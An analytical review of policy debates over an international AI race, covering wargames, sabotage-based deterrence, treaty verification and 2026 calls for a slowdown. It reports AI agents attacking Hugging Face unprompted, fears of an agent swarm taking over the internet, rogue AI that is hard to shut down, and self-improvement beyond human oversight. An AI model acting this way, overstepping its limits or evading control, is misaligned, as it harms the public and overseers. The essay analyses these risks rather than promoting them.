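These findings are the recollections of three people who helped design the game and filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also had to make many judgments during play, so their own views influenced what happened. The rules gave each team conditions for winning, and a player on the last turn has less reason to be careful than a government that has to live with the result. The games can show how a war over AI might start, but not how likely one is. The finding about safety is harder to dismiss, because the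 players should, if anything, have been more cautious than most people. Many of them worked on AI or were training to, and the groups came largely from circles interested in its risks.

RAND has since run exercises in which participants play senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting and recommend a response to an AI crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Believing in a decisive advantage can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if the belief is false.

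### Deterrence by sabotage

Others hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centers. If every state expected this, none would try. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted this would become the default arrangement as states realized what was at stake.

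RAND researchers soon responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack. Mazarr thinks the worst problem is that the arrangement would be very unstable, because each side would be threatening to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He adds that the Cold War comparison is backwards, since nuclear deterrence relied on being able to strike back, not on a constant threat to strike first.

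Sabotage also requires each side to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for one and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects get good enough at keeping out hackers and spies, missile strikes will be the only way left to sabotage them. They also doubt that sabotage could stop progress for long, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. But they don't reject the idea, since even a temporary delay would give safety researchers more time.

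If the RAND researchers are right that the threat isn't credible, that also weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument about war. A rival that couldn't destroy enough of the American project would gain little from a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a secret, closely guarded project would have far fewer sites to hit, and that a threat too weak to deter anyone might still lead to war if desperate leaders acted on it. Mazarr himself accepts that leaders who expected a sudden defeat might be tempted to attack.

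In Root's 2026 model, both sides end up choosing sabotage rather than only threatening it. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues had found that repeated rounds could help countries hold back, so this result depends heavily on how one models the race. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once he includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

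### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that American democracy would be in danger even if the United States built ASI first, kept control of it and avoided a war. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. An AI that could defeat foreign armies could presumably defeat the American one too, so the people controlling it might not need anyone else's cooperation. To prevent this, Katzke and Futerman think the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But this makes the control problem harder, because an AI that can refuse orders is harder to correct if its principles turn out to be wrong.

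Racing requires the project to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public debate or oversight. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, and AI can speed that up only to a limited extent. In Intelligence Rising, partnerships between the American government and AI companies often left the companies with the final say over whether to deploy the most advanced AI.

The United States remained a democracy after building the atomic bomb in secret, but this is a weak objection because people have to operate nuclear weapons, whereas an ASI could act by itself. A better objection is that a democracy might still be more likely than a dictatorship to use ASI well. Katzke and Futerman would also rather live in a world dominated by the United States than by China or Russia if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would after a race. They suspect that ASI may be incompatible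 with democracy however it is built, but going slowly would at least give people time to look for a solution.

### If the winner can't dominate

Katzke and Futerman adopt the idea of a decisive advantage from the people they criticize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it. They accept that very advanced AI might let a country overpower rivals that had only today's AI, but those rivals would have been improving their AI too. If each advance is one step on a ladder, a country on step 30 might dominate one on step 15 but not one on step 29.

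A large lead would also be hard to keep. AI companies were rated at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states. Rivals could therefore steal the leader's models. They could also train their own models on the answers the leader's models give. Turning better AI into large numbers of weapons would also take time. In the game Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. RAND researchers have argued that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI might pull ahead later if they cope better with its risks.

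Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that a small lead could become a huge one within months if AI designs better AI. But they point out that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI wouldn't dominate anyone.

If they are right that the winner probably couldn't dominate, there is much less reason to race, because coming second would be a setback a country could recover from. Katzke and Futerman's argument also becomes much weaker. A rival that can catch up doesn't need to strike first, and an AI that can't defeat foreign armies is less of a threat to its own country's institutions. Gradual progress would also leave more time for safety work. A supporter of racing can't use these doubts to answer Katzke and Futerman without giving up the strongest reason to race, but could still take the more moderate position that AI gives an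 advantage worth competing for, though not one that would make a rival desperate enough to start a war.

How dangerous the race is also depends on why a decisive advantage is in doubt. If progress is gradual, winning is worth less and the race is less dangerous. If the only thing stopping the winner from dominating is that its rivals would sabotage or bomb its data centers, winning is also worth less, but the danger of war remains. Leaders might not believe that progress is gradual, even if it is. Frelinger and Mueller say the danger comes from an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that expectation could start a war even if it is wrong. Scharre's warnings about untested weapons and Tegmark's about AGI that nobody can control don't depend on a decisive advantage.

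## Whether rivals could agree to hold back

Scharre's proposals require the least from a rival. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he wants each military to test its AI thoroughly and keep people in control of its operations, whatever other countries do. States would then encourage one another to do the same by explaining how they test, though not the technical details, and by no longer declaring an arms race. He thinks costly signals, such as heavy spending on safety research or test facilities, might be more convincing than promises to be careful. Joint declarations and codes of conduct might follow, and academics were already discussing such measures when he wrote.

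Tegmark expects each country to restrain itself first. Governments already keep unsafe drugs and aircraft off the market to protect their own citizens. *The Hopium Wars* proposes treating AI the same way, with light rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous systems. AGI would stay off the market until its developers could show that it was controllable. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they would have reason to harmonize them and to force other countries to follow, so that companies couldn't escape to places with weak or corrupt governments. Tegmark thinks tool AI would bring nearly all the benefits people want from AI, so waiting a couple of decades for safe AGI would be worth it.

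Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against building ASI, with inspections to check that both sides comply. They think a treaty covering all AI is infeasible and would leave military drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements.

### Whether tool AI is more than a new name

A reader asked Tegmark about arguments that tool AI isn't safer than other kinds. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so any AI without a quantitative guarantee would fail the standards, and that companies should have to show their products are safe. The reader replied that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself. Tegmark's definition would include an AI agent that works independently, as long as somebody could control it. "Tool AI" is then only a new name for what the field already calls safe or controllable AI, and Tegmark's advice amounts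 to building AI safely.

The proposal would put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show that an AGI was controllable before building it.

It is less clear which existing systems would pass. Narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are easy to control. Another reader asked about o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, and doubted that anyone could give a confident guarantee for it. The agents of 2026 are far more capable, so a strict standard might ban many products companies now sell. A third reader warned that a single question could lead even a harmless assistant to write world-ending code. Tegmark replied that the standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. If so, his strategy would mean giving up more than his essay suggests.

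### What inspectors would have to see

Katzke and Futerman base their account of verification on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough inspection for each side to trust that the other is complying, but inspectors may learn other things as well. For example, someone sent to confirm that a base has no banned missiles will see which weapons it does have. If inspections would reveal too much, a state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

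Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this problem depends on two features of the technology. Inspectors can check compliance without looking very closely if its military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones, and close inspection reveals fewer secrets if the economy and the armed forces don't rely on it for much else. Nuclear technology does fairly well on both counts, but AI in general does badly, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail.

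They think an ASI project is different. It would need the largest data centers, full of recognizable AI chips, and satellites could see these data centers without revealing anything a rival didn't already know. No economy would depend on ASI, because nobody would have built it yet. States could also keep the computers that run military AI separate from those used for training, so inspectors would have no reason to go near the military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could catch some of what satellites missed.

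Vaynman and Volpe have since written about AGI themselves, and they are less hopeful. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work identically. Monitoring it would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as keeping access to lucrative markets. Labeling military systems might help with the weapons Scharre worries about, but it wouldn't reveal whether a commercial laboratory was close to building ASI.

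Katzke and Futerman could reply that the chapter is about AI with many uses, whereas their treaty would cover one kind of project. But the most likely way to reach ASI is through the general-purpose models that companies already sell and increasingly use to help build their successors. The chips, data centers and methods needed to build ASI are already part of the economy, even if ASI itself may not be. An inspector would have to distinguish a training run for next year's product from one for ASI, and they might be the same run.

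Large data centers may also not reliably show what a country is building. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of ASI training, or if developers could spread the training over many sites.

Algorithms are already improving fast, so a treaty that limited the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match today's result with a thirty-sixth of the computation. One of Tegmark's readers had predicted that within about ten years, dangerous AI would come within reach of small private data centers and then of home computers. The reader thought governments would then have to confiscate the more powerful computers,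 but didn't believe any would go that far.

Chips still matter a great deal, and Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models. But inspectors would have to track the chips used in many ordinary experiments, not only in a few enormous training runs, and the more they saw of a country's research, the more secrets they would learn.

Katzke and Futerman point out that verification doesn't have to be perfect. Satellite pictures might be enough for a state that needs only 11% confidence in its rival, but surely not for one that needs 90%. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to matter most at the beginning, because each side would trust the other more as it saw the other keep the treaty. They regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Better technology would still help. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster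 work on verification tools for parties that distrust each other, and Akash, a forum commenter, noted that Anthropic had committed to research on verification.

### Breaking out of a treaty

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner doubted treaties for a different reason. He thought "breakout" would be too easy, using the nuclear arms control term for a country abandoning its commitments and dashing for the bomb. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country that cheated would gain little, because the other side would notice and start building too. But it would still gain the time before anyone noticed. Inspectors who need six months to catch a violation are fast enough if the last stretch to ASI takes ten years, but may be too late if it takes one, as Aschenbrenner expects.

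Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint is so desirable because AI could improve suddenly. But sudden improvement would also make breaking an agreement most tempting and leave the least time to detect it. They don't want airstrikes on illegal data centers, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has said countries should be willing to carry out. They think the prospect of war might be enough to enforce an agreement once leaders understood the danger.

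Supporters of racing prefer to rely on a lead. Aschenbrenner thought a country could slow down for safety if it was two years ahead, but not if it was two months ahead. *23 low-regret recommendations* likewise calls for the United States to extend its lead over China, to allow more time to manage the risks and to gain leverage. But a lead only helps if the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of it.

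Sarah Kreps questions whether going slowly is safer. She argues in a chapter of the 2025 collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. Good inspections would reduce the uncertainty Kreps worries about, but a slowdown without them might prolong it.

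### What to do if China refused

One reader asked Tegmark what the United States should do if China clearly wanted AGI as fast as possible. He replied that the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would each stop without a deal once they understood the danger, because neither would benefit from letting a company build something that could overthrow it. He blamed a disinformation campaign for keeping both from understanding this so far.

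This fits his view of the race, but the question was about leaders who remained unconvinced. Another reader pointed out that some leaders would risk losing control of AGI to stop the other side from taking over. Either country could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military.

Katzke and Futerman give a state even less reason to hold back alone. In their trust dilemma, China's refusal to hold back would push the United States into racing and expose it to the dangers they describe. Scharre's argument would suffer least if rivals did not cooperate. He warns that nobody can guarantee China's or Russia's good faith, but better American testing would be worth having anyway.

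The AGI Rideout strategy is designed to work without anyone's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller would make the AI industry more resilient and build defenses against fast-changing AI weapons, so that a rival had less to gain by attacking. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they aim neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. The strategy could reduce the risk of war even if diplomacy failed, but it offers much less protection against loss of control, since data centers that are hard for an enemy to knock out might also make a rogue AI harder to shut down.

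The evidence on what China wants is mixed. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in computing power. A country racing to AGI would invest this way, but so would one that mainly wanted to use AI throughout its economy. Tegmark thought in 2024 that Chinese leaders seemed more worried about extinction than Western ones, though one of his readers found the evidence for this fairly weak.

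Even a worried government might reject the terms on offer. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" and offer to give it up in return for a mutual slowdown.

Others doubt that the United States needs China's agreement yet. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI progress on its own, since no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, slowing American progress would slow them too, but only until they caught up.

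### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei, the best-known advocate of the entente strategy, asked his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. But he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

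His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

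This is a real change from the 2024 plan, which called for "scaling quickly", but Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and reports his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

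That condition makes the plan hard to carry out. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and Amodei wants a year or two to slow down. Democracies can't get that much time by slowing down unilaterally, so they need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants both. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If Goldstein and Salib are right, controls meant to keep China behind would give it a reason to refuse an agreement, unless the United States was willing to bargain over them.

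Bauschard argues that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. A large American lead could also make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead is supposed to prevent. Bauschard also complains, less fairly, that whenever Amodei discusses China, he assumes AI will stay obedient. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too.

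Amodei has not adopted Tegmark's position either. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Supporting a freeze he considers infeasible commits him to little, but it makes verification central to his position, as it is to Katzke and Futerman's.

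### What companies and governments have done since

Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that rival executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay within a day. Mok also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two years earlier, Tegmark had challenged supporters of the entente to produce such a plan.

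Not everyone was persuaded. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, noted that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

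OpenAI agreed, and it had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman told staff that the company was considering slower development, and Mok reports that he ruled out selling shares to the public that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do. So a leading company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. But it can keep training stronger models while it delays a launch, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would give up a year.

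A writer for AI Impacts, a research group, asked what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing on a pause, when all four say AI is extremely dangerous. One obstacle is the law. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company could slow down alone without that support, but it would risk falling behind.

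Governments have moved more cautiously. Parekh summed up the weekend after Amodei's essay as "Washington and Beijing pass". Later that month, the Trump White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. It also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said encouraged other companies to admit outside evaluators.

The hotline resembles the confidence-building measures Scharre recommended in 2021, and it doesn't require either country to stop building more powerful AI. The law Amodei outlined in his November essay would go further. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, it would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without meaningful human oversight. An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so any agreement with China would have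 to be reached separately.
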